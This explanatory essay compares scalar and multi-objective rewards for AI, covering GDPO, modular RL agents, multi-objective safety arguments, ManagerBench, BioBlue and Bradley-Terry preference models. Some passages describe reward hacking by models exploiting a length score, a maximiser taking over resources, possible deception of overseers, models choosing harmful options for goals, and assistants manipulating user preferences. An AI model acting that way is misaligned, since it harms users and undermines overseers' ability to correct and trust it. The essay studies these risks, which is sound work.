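The table below shows what would follow for each of the four claims if the common-currency view were true, partly true or false. "Partly true" means brains use one scale for some choices but rely on habits or shortcuts for others. Evidence about how brains learn would bear more directly on the second claim than evidence about how they choose, but it would still have to show that the reward was enough.

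| Claim | If the view is true | If it is partly true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One reward can express any goal | The proofs stay the same, but it becomes more plausible that people can rank most options | The proofs stay the same, and people may be able to rank only some options | The proofs stay the same, but gaps in people's rankings become more plausible |
| 2. One reward is enough to produce intelligence | Slight support, because the scale could still come from several rewards | Almost no change | Almost no change, because an agent can learn from one reward and choose without a common scale |
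| 3. Brains use one scale of value | True | True for some kinds of choice | False |
| 4. Designers should use one reward | Doesn't follow, because designers have different aims and constraints from evolution | Doesn't follow, though a mix of ways of choosing may be worth trying | Doesn't follow, because one reward may still suit some AI systems |

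## Should an AI be given one reward or several?

Findings about brains don't settle claim 4, so a designer has to judge it by how AI systems behave under each kind of reward. Developers who want several things from a system usually measure several things. But the system can only take one action at a time, so something has to combine the measurements before the system acts. The designs below differ mainly in where they combine them.

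### How a language model's scores become one number

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and several kinds of scorer may grade them:

- a preference model, which is a network that predicts which answer people would prefer
- a check of correctness, such as comparing a result with the known solution or running code on tests
- a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a grader, often another language model, marks one by one
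- a safety score, which falls when an answer gives dangerous help

Some of these scores already combine several qualities. If a rubric gives 5 points for accuracy, 3 for evidence and 2 for clear writing, an accurate, clear answer with no evidence gets 7 out of 10. With a preference model, the combining happens even earlier, when a person weighs accuracy, tone and everything else at once to pick the better of two answers.

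Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the usual next step, which is to add up the scores and pass the total to an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a policy-gradient method with no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average total serves as the baseline. Each answer then gets an **advantage**:

advantage = (answer's total − group's average) / group's standard deviation

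Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

### What gets lost on the way

Suppose the model writes two answers to a maths problem, and each answer can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns 1 point, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both points instead, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. Training therefore pushes the model as strongly towards an answer that meets one criterion as towards an answer that meets both.

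Liu and colleagues' alternative, called GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each score and adds the advantages afterwards. It then rescales them across the whole batch of questions, so that they don't grow with the number of scores. Before that rescaling, the results are:

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
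| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GRPO received two different totals, 1 and 2, and the difference disappeared when it divided by the standard deviation. The same would have happened with a single mark out of 2, so this isn't an argument against scalar rewards.

Adding up the scores also hides which criterion an answer met. A correct answer that is too long and a wrong answer that is short both total 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO helps here too. In their example, two answers earn only the first point and a third earns only the second. All three total 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. GDPO gives them advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 from the first score, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 from the second. With equal weights these cancel out, and the model again learns nothing. That result seems right if the two criteria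 matter equally.

GDPO also discards some information that a plain sum would keep. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the score for correctness ran from −3 to 3 and the score for format was 0 or 1. In a group of two answers, one might get 3 for correctness and 0 for format, and the other −3 and 1. Their totals are 3 and −2, so GRPO ranks the first higher. GDPO converts both the correctness gap and the format gap to ±0.71, so the answers tie. The experiment used four answers per question, which makes exact ties rarer.

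Whether that is a flaw depends on what the designer wants. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that turns sheet music into programs, notes the opposite danger. In a plain sum, the score that varies most can dominate even if the designer gave the other scores substantial weight. Both methods therefore set an exchange rate between the scores, which depends on the designer's choice of units in GRPO and on how much each score happens to vary within a group in GDPO.

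### Does separating the scores improve training?

Liu and colleagues first trained two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to call external tools such as search functions. They ran each method five times. The smaller model's average accuracy was 30.2% under GRPO and 32.8% under GDPO, and the share of its outputs in the correct format was 76.3% under GRPO and 80.7% under GDPO. The larger model gained less from GDPO, improving by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

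They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example above, this restores the difference between earning 1 point and earning 2. But the model trained this way never learned the format, scoring 0% on it, so keeping that difference can't fully explain GDPO's advantage. Putting the two scores on the same scale may matter more.

Next, the researchers trained three models on competition maths, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Across five tests of each model, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in 4 and equally accurate in 1.

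In the plotted training runs, the models first learned to be brief. One reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers exceeded the length limit, so halving the weight came nowhere near halving its influence. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

What worked better was to give the point for length only if the answer was also correct. A wrong answer then earns 0, a correct but long one earns 1, and a correct and short one earns 2. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the results were:

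| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate point for length | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate point for length | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With a separate point for length, both GRPO and GDPO left the model less accurate than before training. Changing the rule for the length point raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO, about as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO did. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a three-point gap is roughly one problem.

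The new rule is still a scalar reward, but it isn't a weighted sum of correctness and length. The delivery robot's trouble came from restricting its reward to a weighted sum.

For programming problems, Liu and colleagues added a third score for code that runs without errors. On one set of contest problems, this lowered the share of programs with errors from 14.1% to 3.9% under GRPO and from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO. The pass rate on tests rose by about two points under GRPO and barely changed under GDPO. Adding the third score reduced errors far more than the choice between GRPO and GDPO did.

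These experiments support normalising each reward separately in small models trained on scores that a program can check. They don't include preference models or safety scores, which are noisier and more open to dispute. GDPO also isn't a full vector-reward agent, because the model still learns from one combined advantage per answer and stores no separate prediction for each objective.

### One learner for each need

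A more thorough separation gives every objective its own learner. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared this design with a single learner in a simulated grid world with four resources, each most plentiful around a different point. The agent had an internal level for each resource, which fell a little at every step. All four levels started at 0.5, and the agent had to raise them to 5 and hold them there. It could see the nearby squares and its own levels. It had a single run of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

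The single learner was rewarded for reducing its total deficit, following Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model. The modular agent had four learners, one for each resource. All four received the same inputs, but each was rewarded only for its own resource. Each learner estimated the value of moving in each of the four directions. The agent added up the four estimates for each direction and usually moved in the direction with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so size doesn't explain why the modular agent did better.

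Reinforcement-learning agents normally need to act at random for a while, or they may settle on the first decent behaviour they find. The single learner did better the longer this random period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well as the best single learners, or better, with almost no random period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also produces exploration for the others. When the learner for water moves the agent across the grid, the learner for food gets data from places it would not have sent the agent.

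Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above any value the networks had encountered. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept those three steady.

That second result may be due more to the reward formula than to having one reward. The single learner's deficit was the square root of the sum of the four deviations, each raised to the fourth power. A level stuck at 20 is 15 above its target and adds 50,625 to that sum. When the other levels are on target, bringing a level from 2 away from its target to 1 away earns √16 − √1 = 3. With one level stuck at 20, the same improvement earns √50,641 − √50,626, or about 0.03. The single learner's reward for looking after its other needs had therefore shrunk about ninetyfold, while the modular agent's separate rewards hadn't changed. A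 fairer comparison would use a single learner whose reward is the sum of those four separate rewards, but the 2022 experiments don't include one.

The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports simulations in a variety of environments. The modular agents again explored without being made to. They also coped better than single learners with changing environments and kept their levels more stable as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes these two advantages partly to the exploration and partly to more efficient representation.

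Adding up the learners' estimates also has a weakness. In standard Q-learning, the method behind these agents, each learner values an action as if that learner alone will choose every later action. Suppose a robot is one step from food and one step from water, in a trial that ends when it reaches either. Going to the food is worth 1 to the food learner and 0 to the water learner, for a total of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step is worth 0.9 to each learner, because each learner's estimate assumes the robot will go to that learner's target next. The total for waiting is 1.8, so the robot waits. The totals are the same at the next step, so it waits again. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, which makes waiting less attractive.

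They cite Hayden and Niv's doubts about a common currency as one reason to try separate learners. But the modular agent adds up the four estimates, so it still compares its options on one scale, like the animal at the lake.

### The case for safety

Vamplew and colleagues want several rewards for a different reason, which is safety. Silver and his co-authors had imagined an agent that earns 1 for every round pebble it collects, and that might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and eventually found a corporation to get more pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources and enslaves humanity to make paperclips. An agent with a separate objective for safety would have at least some reason to stop before it did that kind of harm.

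A scalar reward could include a penalty for harm too, so their case depends on what separate objectives add. They argue that separate objectives let people see the trade-offs. Suppose a self-driving car can take a 20-minute route with a three-in-a-million risk of injury or a 25-minute route with a one-in-a-million risk. If the reward deducts 1 for each minute and 2 for each one-in-a-million risk, the routes score −26 and −27, and the car takes the faster one. Someone who sees only the scores would think the routes were almost equally good. With the separate figures, they could see that the car took three times the risk of injury to save five minutes.

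Separate objectives could also help an agent notice when it should ask for help. In Vamplew and colleagues' example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. It could hand the decision to a person, or shut down safely if nobody is available. If the parrot flies into the production line, there may be no time for either, so the system would have to act and report its action afterwards so people can review it.

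They build this into a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent first learns a set of policies, each best for a different way of weighing the objectives. It selects one and acts on it, and an overseer reviews the result. If the factory system predicted the danger to the parrot but gave it too little weight, the overseer can switch it to another policy without retraining. If it predicted the danger wrongly, it needs more training. If it had no objective for animals, the designers have to change the system itself.

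The argument is attractive partly because the authors don't expect designers to get the reward right the first time. People disagree about ethics, engineers are rarely ethicists, and priorities change over the life of a system. But the paper reports no experiments testing whether overseers catch more mistakes this way.

Even with several rewards, somebody has to choose the trade-off between the objectives, and can choose badly. If the designers of a self-driving car give too little weight to injury, the car will take the faster, more dangerous route whether it receives one number or two. Separate numbers do make the mistake easier to find.

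A designer can get part of the benefit without a vector reward by training on the sum and recording each score that goes into it. Liu and colleagues did this and saw correctness fall while the length score rose. But these records only cover what has already happened, whereas an agent that predicts each objective separately can show the trade-off before it acts.

An agent can also exploit any one of its rewards. In the maths experiment, a short wrong answer earned the full point for length, and the models quickly learned to earn that point. Extra measures help if they have different weaknesses, since an answer that exploits a flaw in one may score badly on another. But if the same grader model scores accuracy, tone and safety, one trick might raise all three scores. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one flawed measure can also outweigh losses on the rest. Designers can limit this by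 capping each measure or by making further gains count for less and less.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they can't follow, and that giving it several objectives wouldn't guarantee control over it. They think trying to oversee it this way would still be better than having no oversight. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much protection the approach would give.

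### Do language models keep several goals in balance?

A system can understand each of its objectives and still handle conflicts between them badly. *ManagerBench* (2025) has language models choose between an option that serves an operational goal and one that avoids harm. The models' ratings of which option was more harmful broadly matched people's, yet many models still chose harmful options to reach the goal. The problem lay in how they prioritised the objectives, which a list of rewards does not specify.

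Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested balance over longer periods. They put two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in charge of four simple text-only simulations:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest a resource without exhausting it or changing the harvest abruptly |
| One bodily need | Keep a level near its target despite random changes |
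| Two bodily needs | Do the same for two independent levels |
| Diminishing returns | Split up to 10 units per step between two goals and keep the totals even |

Each model did 10 runs of each task, and each run lasted 100 steps. After every step the model saw its whole history and a separate figure for each kind of reward, but no overall total. For the bodily needs, each unit the model consumed earned 1. If the level went 11 above its target, the model lost 110 at every step until the level came back down. Increasing one quantity without limit therefore scored very badly in the feedback the model saw.

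Some runs went well throughout. Many others went well for tens of steps before the models started pushing one quantity ever higher, neglecting an objective or repeating their own earlier actions. When a level was too high, the models could wait and do nothing if they had one need to manage, but often couldn't if they had two, even though the needs were independent. GPT-4o mini tended to let the renewable resource grow to its maximum, which was sensible, but then harvested too little of it.

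Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret this as a drift towards maximising a single objective, and they argue that the models aren't just losing track of the task. The evidence for this is limited. They found many of the patterns by manually reading logs, and a model that copies its last few actions could look like a maximiser if those actions happened to be large. They acknowledge that copying might explain the runaway cases. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

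The experiment also doesn't test vector rewards in the sense used here, because the rewards were text in the prompt and never changed the models' parameters. It does show that giving a system a separate figure for each objective isn't enough to make it balance the objectives, even when balancing them would earn more on every measure that matters.

### A reward that changes with the user

Silver and Sutton propose to keep a scalar reward, a single number that trains the agent, but let it adapt to the user. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a critical essay, describes the scheme as having two levels. The upper level represents what the user wants, and the lower level selects and combines measurements into the reward. A little feedback from the user could then steer a large amount of learning. If a user of the health assistant complains of exhaustion, for instance, the system could give more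 weight to sleep and less to steps.

This answers one of Vamplew and colleagues' objections, that a scalar reward fixes the weights permanently. The weights can change, and the user doesn't have to write them down.

The essay objects that Silver and Sutton don't specify which measurements should become rewards, which should take priority when two conflict, or how to stop the agent from exploiting its reward. A designer using a vector reward faces the same problems. An agent could also raise a user's satisfaction in the wrong way, for example by setting easy targets and praising every result.

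An adaptive reward also suits a learner that predicts sleep, steps and heart rate separately better than one that stores only totals. Each time the weights changed, the first learner could apply the new ones at once, while the second would have out-of-date values, as in the lake example. So Silver and Sutton's proposal might work best with the kind of agent that Vamplew and colleagues recommend, even though the reward at any moment would be one number.

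### Which claims have been tested?

| Claim | Support so far | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising scores separately improves training | Experiments on language models with up to 7 billion parameters | Larger models, with preference and safety scores included |
| One learner per need explores and adapts better | Simulations of agents with a few bodily needs | A single learner trained on the sum of the separate rewards |
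| Language models drift towards one objective | Short simulations with two models from 2024 | Current models, including some trained on similar tasks |
| Separate objectives make an AI easier to oversee | Argument | Overseers looking for planted mistakes, with and without separate predictions |
| An adaptive scalar reward keeps an agent on its user's goals | A proposal | Trials in which the user's goals change or conflict |

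The claims about learning have some experimental support, but these studies provide none for the claim that matters most for safety. A test of that claim with today's systems wouldn't be hard to design.

Whether to use one reward or several probably depends on the AI's job. For a maths tutor with two or three checkable scores, carefully combining them into one reward may be enough, as long as the developers also record each score. An assistant that serves many people for years is more likely to meet new conflicts and changing priorities, so the extra computation needed to predict each reward separately seems easier to justify.

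## What follows for AI systems that learn values from human choices?

Engineers who learn a reward from people's choices, rather than writing it by hand, have to account for how brains choose, because brains produce the data. If people choose in ways that a single score can't describe, an AI that assumes a single score will infer their preferences incorrectly.

### One hidden score per option

The preference models that help to train language models mostly rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The **Bradley-Terry model** gives every option a hidden score, s. The chance that someone picks A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

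P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they choose. A network gives each answer a score, and the gap between the two scores determines the predicted chance that each will be chosen. With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers adjust the network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible, then use the score as the reward.

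Under this model, the odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A has to beat C by 6 to 1, even if nobody has compared A with C.

For three or more options, the usual extension is a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option's share of the choices is proportional to e raised to its score, so the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on the other options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that AI researchers use the same rule, which they call Boltzmann rationality, to infer rewards from people's actions, adding a parameter for how reliably a person picks the best option.

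### When a third option changes the odds

Suppose people are evenly split between A, a detailed answer, and B, a brief one. A developer then adds S, another detailed answer much like A. The choices for detail now divide between A and S, while the choices for brevity still go to B:

| Answers on offer | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | |
| A, B and S | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Psychologists call this the **similarity effect**. To fit the three-way choices, a single-score model has to make B twice as strong as A, so it predicts that people will choose B over A two times in three, when they actually do so half the time. A language model trained on these scores would learn to be brief, although people have no overall preference for brevity.

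Converting the choices into pairs causes the same error. When someone picks B from the three answers, a developer might record that B beat A and that B beat S. Out of 100 people, 50 would produce a record of B beating A and 25 would produce a record of A beating B, so the ratio is again two to one. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) warns against a similar shortcut with survey data about which items are alike. It reports that violations of Luce's rule were as common in randomly generated questions as in questions designed to produce them.

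A different formula wouldn't help as long as each option keeps a fixed score. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, give the example of a high-quality car, A, that 55% of buyers prefer to an economical one, B. Adding a second high-quality car splits A's share evenly, so each gets 27.5% and B leads with 45%. If a higher score always means a larger share, A can't be ahead of B in one case and behind it in the other.

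### How shifting attention could produce the effect

Roe and his colleagues developed **multialternative decision field theory** to explain such results. In this theory, a person compares the options on one attribute at a time. Each option's score rises or falls according to how far it is above or below the average of the others on that attribute. Attention may then shift to another attribute, and these changes add up until the person runs out of time or one option's total reaches a threshold.

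Say that A and S both rate 8 for detail and 2 for brevity, and B rates 2 and 8. At each moment, the totals change by:

| Attention on | A | S | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 8 − 5 = +3 | 8 − 5 = +3 | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| Brevity | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 8 − 2 = +6 |

Suppose attention is equally likely to land on either attribute and the person takes whichever option is ahead when time runs out. If brevity has had more attention, B wins. If detail has had more, A and S are tied, and small random fluctuations decide between them. A therefore wins 25% of the time, B 50% and S 25%. Without S, A and B would each win half the time.

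The theory also explains the **attraction effect**, in which adding an option that is worse than A in every way makes A more popular. In the theory, options inhibit one another, and similar options do so more strongly. The inferior option's total soon becomes negative, which reverses its inhibition and raises A's total.

Other theories produce these effects too. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* presents a rival model that accounts for both, along with the **compromise effect**, in which people favour an option between two extremes. *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) reproduces all three effects in simulations just by assuming that people spend more time comparing similar options. Observing the similarity effect therefore doesn't show which process caused it.

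### A shortcut that goes round in circles

People can also choose without adding anything up. With the **priority heuristic**, they compare options on the most important attribute and stop if the difference is large enough. Otherwise they move on to the next attribute.

Imagine someone who judges answers this way. They pick the more accurate answer if the gap is over 10 points, and otherwise the shorter one:

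| Answer | Accuracy | Words |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 600 |
| Y | 82 | 400 |
| Z | 74 | 200 |

The person chooses Y over X and Z over Y, because each gap in accuracy is only 8 points, but chooses X over Z, where the gap is 16. Each answer wins one comparison and loses one, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, even though the person's choices are perfectly predictable.

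Shortcuts like this describe some choices well. Hayden and Niv note that heuristic accounts are better than a utility curve at matching what people will pay to play Bernoulli's coin game. A curve that fitted those payments would flatten too quickly to fit people's other choices.

People also change how they make choices to suit the problem. Sripada cites research showing that they use shortcuts when a few attributes are enough to identify the best option, and weigh attributes more fully when many of them matter. He argues that people learn the value of each method and use it to choose between them. Even if he is right, a preference model is trained only on the final choices. A model trained on quick judgements of short answers might therefore generalise badly to long reports, which the same people would judge differently.

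### Are there preferences to find?

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed that people often have no stored preference and construct one when asked. One reason to think so is that different ways of asking get different answers. Someone may choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews many findings of this kind.

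Hayden and Niv take such results as evidence against an inner scale of value. They argue that if the brain used one scale every time, different measures of value should agree.

Sripada replies that critics confuse two kinds of common currency. An **axiomatic** currency is the economist's utility function, which summarises a person's preferences and exists only if those preferences are consistent. A **mechanistic** currency is a quantity in the brain that helps cause choices. The person in the decision-field example adds up all their comparisons on one scale, but their choices still violate Luce's rule. Inconsistent choices therefore rule out an axiomatic currency but not a mechanistic one.

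That reply works as a defence of the common-currency hypothesis but not of the single-score model. In the example, A's running total rises or falls by 3 at each step when S is present and by 6 when it isn't. None of these totals is what A is worth to the person. The stable quantities are the ratings for detail and brevity and the tendency to attend to each, and a Bradley-Terry model estimates none of them. Conversely, even if Hayden and Niv are right that brains rarely compute values, one score might still predict people's choices well within a narrow task. For an AI that learns from choices, the consistency of those choices matters more than whether the brain has a common currency.

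Experiments can also change preferences without changing what a good offers. Hayden and Niv cite a 2020 paper by Schonberg and Katz on such changes. In one procedure, people look at pictures of snacks and press a button whenever a tone accompanies a picture. Later they tend to choose the snacks paired with a tone over others they had valued equally, even though the snacks are the same and pressing the button earned no reward. An AI that learned from the later choices would assign those snacks a higher value.

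That conclusion isn't clearly wrong, because the person may now really want them. But it means an assistant could improve its measured success by changing what users want, for example by repeatedly drawing attention to the things it does well. Collecting preferences can also change them. According to Kanwal and Tran, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Somebody who compares hundreds of chatbot answers a day may gradually develop tastes they didn't have at the start.

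### How far do the laboratory effects carry over?

*Where are the context effects?* reports a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations. On average, the similarity, attraction and compromise effects all reliably changed the relative shares of the original options. Under Luce's rule, those relative shares shouldn't change.

But small changes to an experiment can reverse the effects. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) describes studies that presented the same information in two layouts. With each option in its own row, people showed attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. With each option in its own column, they showed the similarity effect, a reversed compromise effect and little or no attraction effect. A correction for similarity that works on one annotation website could therefore increase errors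 on another with a different layout.

The attraction effect also depends on the kind of attribute. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) found a robust effect for attributes that people see as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, but a reversed effect for attributes such as colour, which it tested on 6,005 adults. Chatbot answers differ in length, which is an amount, and in tone and style, which mostly aren't.

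The largest test on chatbots, a preprint by Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) titled *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, uses 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Because each vote involves only two options, researchers can't observe a third option taking votes from a similar one. But similarity should still affect choices between two options. Suppose answer S is answer A with a spelling mistake corrected. Both might beat answer B half the time, so a single-score model would rate them equal, yet nearly everyone would pick S over A.

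The votes showed a milder version of this pattern. Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score gap between related models by a factor, k, and estimated k from the data:

| Models compared | k |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 (the reference) |
| From the same lab | 1.12 |
| Different sizes of one generation | 1.26 |
| Different versions of one model | 1.37 |

When k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. For example, the larger of two Llama 3 models won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. The estimate for versions is the least certain because it ranges from about 1.2 to 1.4, depending on how the analysis treats ties.

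These errors hardly affect the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. They could matter more in training, where people often compare two answers from the same model. In human judgements of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that k was 1.17 for such pairs, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone, and they regard the question as unresolved.

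The researchers also tested three-way choices, using four language models as judges. Adding a near-copy of one answer raised the odds that a judge would choose the unrelated answer over the original by about 10%. Those odds would have doubled if the near-copy had been equally strong and had taken all its votes from the original. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift was smaller and could have been zero. In a data set of ratings by 1,396 people, the effect was clear for only one pair of related models. The 25–50–25 pattern therefore illustrates well what can go wrong, but it probably overstates the problem for chatbots.

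### One torn person or two groups?

Pooled votes have a further ambiguity, which Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge in their own results. The same 25–50–25 pattern could come from people who each waver between detail and brevity, or from a population in which half always want detail and half always want brevity.

A preference model trained on pooled votes gives the same scores to a population of people who are each torn between two answers and a population of two groups with settled, opposing tastes, if the votes split the same way. Asking each person several times would distinguish the two populations, because people who are torn would change their answers and the others wouldn't. The right response also differs. A person who is torn may need more information or time, or may be happy with either answer. Two groups with settled tastes could get different answers, but if they have to share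 one system, someone must decide how to treat the group that loses out.

Comparisons of pairs can hide even more than that. Consider two populations that rank answers A, B and C:

| Population | Half of the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B |

In both populations, people split equally on every pair of answers. But B is nobody's favourite in population 1 and the favourite of half the people in population 2. With one anonymous comparison per person, a developer could not tell the populations apart, however much data they collected. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that when annotators differ, identifying their preferences requires rankings of three or more answers. In this example, several comparisons from each person would also work if the developer recorded who made them.

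Disagreement between people can also look like inconsistency. If three people each have consistent preferences, but one ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Modelling how people choose

One remedy is to replace the single-score formula with a better model of how people choose. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes a neural network that splits an option's score into a basic score and adjustments for the other options on offer. For the three answers above, every basic score could be 0, with A and S each losing 0.69 when the other is present. A and S then each have a strength of e^−0.69, or about 0.5, compared with 1 for B. The model predicts shares of 25%, 50% and 25% for A, B and S, and an even split when only A and B are offered.

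This flexible model needs many choices from varied sets, because 20 options require 380 adjustments for pairs alone. The same chatbot answer rarely appears twice, so the model would also have to predict the adjustments from features of the text. The developer still has to decide which number to use as the reward. The basic score is an obvious candidate, but it leaves out context, and people always choose in some context.

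A simpler correction provides part of the benefit. Bakshi and colleagues added four to six parameters for similarity and ties, which roughly halved the error in the predicted odds between related models. Most of the improvement in predicting votes came from handling ties better. When they applied the same correction, unchanged, to newer models, they couldn't establish that it still improved the predicted odds.

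A more basic problem is that we can't tell from people's behaviour alone what they want and what they do by mistake. Someone who keeps eating cake may like it, or may be trying to avoid it and failing. In principle, the same behaviour even fits a person who always tries to get what they least want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem.

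Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An AI would then treat a habit as a way to avoid effortful planning, and give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. This rules out the absurd explanations. The assumption could still mislead the AI, because people sometimes think longest about choices where they care little either way, such as Hayden and Niv's example of which brand of tuna to buy.

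### Asking about attributes and allowing "I can't say"

Developers can ask people directly which answer is more accurate and which is easier to read, instead of inferring these attributes from overall choices. They then need a separate judgement about how much accuracy is worth giving up for readability, as a designer does when training on several rewards. The finding that monkeys compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability is a small reason to think people would find such questions natural.

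Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of human decisions along these lines. A person evaluates the options by each of the values that bear on the choice, weighs these evaluations against one another where possible, and then decides. Citing Hayden and Niv, they allow that habits can bypass these stages. An AI using this model can learn why someone preferred an answer, which gives it a better chance of predicting what they would want in a new situation. But asking about each value separately also has context effects. A question about accuracy draws attention to it and may change how much it counts in the final choice.

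The weighing stage may also fail to produce a ranking. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and still not consider the two equally good. A scalar reward can't represent this, as Abel and colleagues also point out, and a "tie" button would record it as indifference.

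A small improvement to one option can show whether a person is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. An extra $100 for one of two jobs should settle the choice for someone who is indifferent, but someone who can't compare the jobs may be just as undecided as before.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such gaps with vector rewards or ranges of value. If one option is worth between 4 and 7 and another between 5 and 6, the AI shouldn't assume that either is better. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) takes a related approach that leaves some pairs of options unranked.

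Some context effects may come from these gaps. Suppose a reader prefers essay B to essay D but can't rank a poem against either. The poem could then come first, second or last in a complete ranking. If the reader is equally likely to give any of these three rankings, B comes out ahead of the poem two times in three. Without D, only two rankings are possible, and if they are equally likely, B comes out ahead half the time. Adding the worse essay makes the reader more likely to rank B above the poem, as in the attraction effect, although the reader's underlying preferences haven't changed.

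An AI that recognises a gap can ask the person, present both options or leave the choice alone. This takes time, and an assistant that did it for every minor decision would be useless. It makes most sense for choices that are important and hard to reverse.

### Moving beyond preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think better models of preference aren't enough. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason, and it may change from one situation to the next. They argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. Reward learning would remain useful for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale.

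This would reduce some of the problems. "Did the answer admit its uncertainty?" is a narrower question than "Which answer do you prefer?", so people's attention is less likely to shift between attributes. But people would still have to judge whether an answer met the standard, and the wording of the question or the other answers on screen could influence them. Negotiation also doesn't guarantee agreement, especially among people with different values.

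Kanwal and Tran go further and treat AI's influence on preferences as the main problem. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and broad values, all of which can change as people use a system. They argue that designers should regulate this influence so that, among other things, the system doesn't manipulate people and they would endorse the changes on reflection.

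The snack experiments support their starting point, since even a tone and a button press can shift what people choose. Deciding which changes are acceptable is difficult. A system might persuade someone to value exercise more, and the person might then sincerely endorse the change because of that persuasion. Asking people what they want before they use a system, and again some time after they stop, would give designers at least some protection against this.

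### What would brain data add?

Brain recordings can reveal how someone reached a choice when the choice itself doesn't. The monkeys' choices between drinks fitted a weighted sum, but their neural activity, eye movements and mistakes showed that they were comparing the drinks attribute by attribute. Similar evidence from people could help researchers decide which model of choice to use, and a better model should predict more accurately what people will choose from a new set of options.

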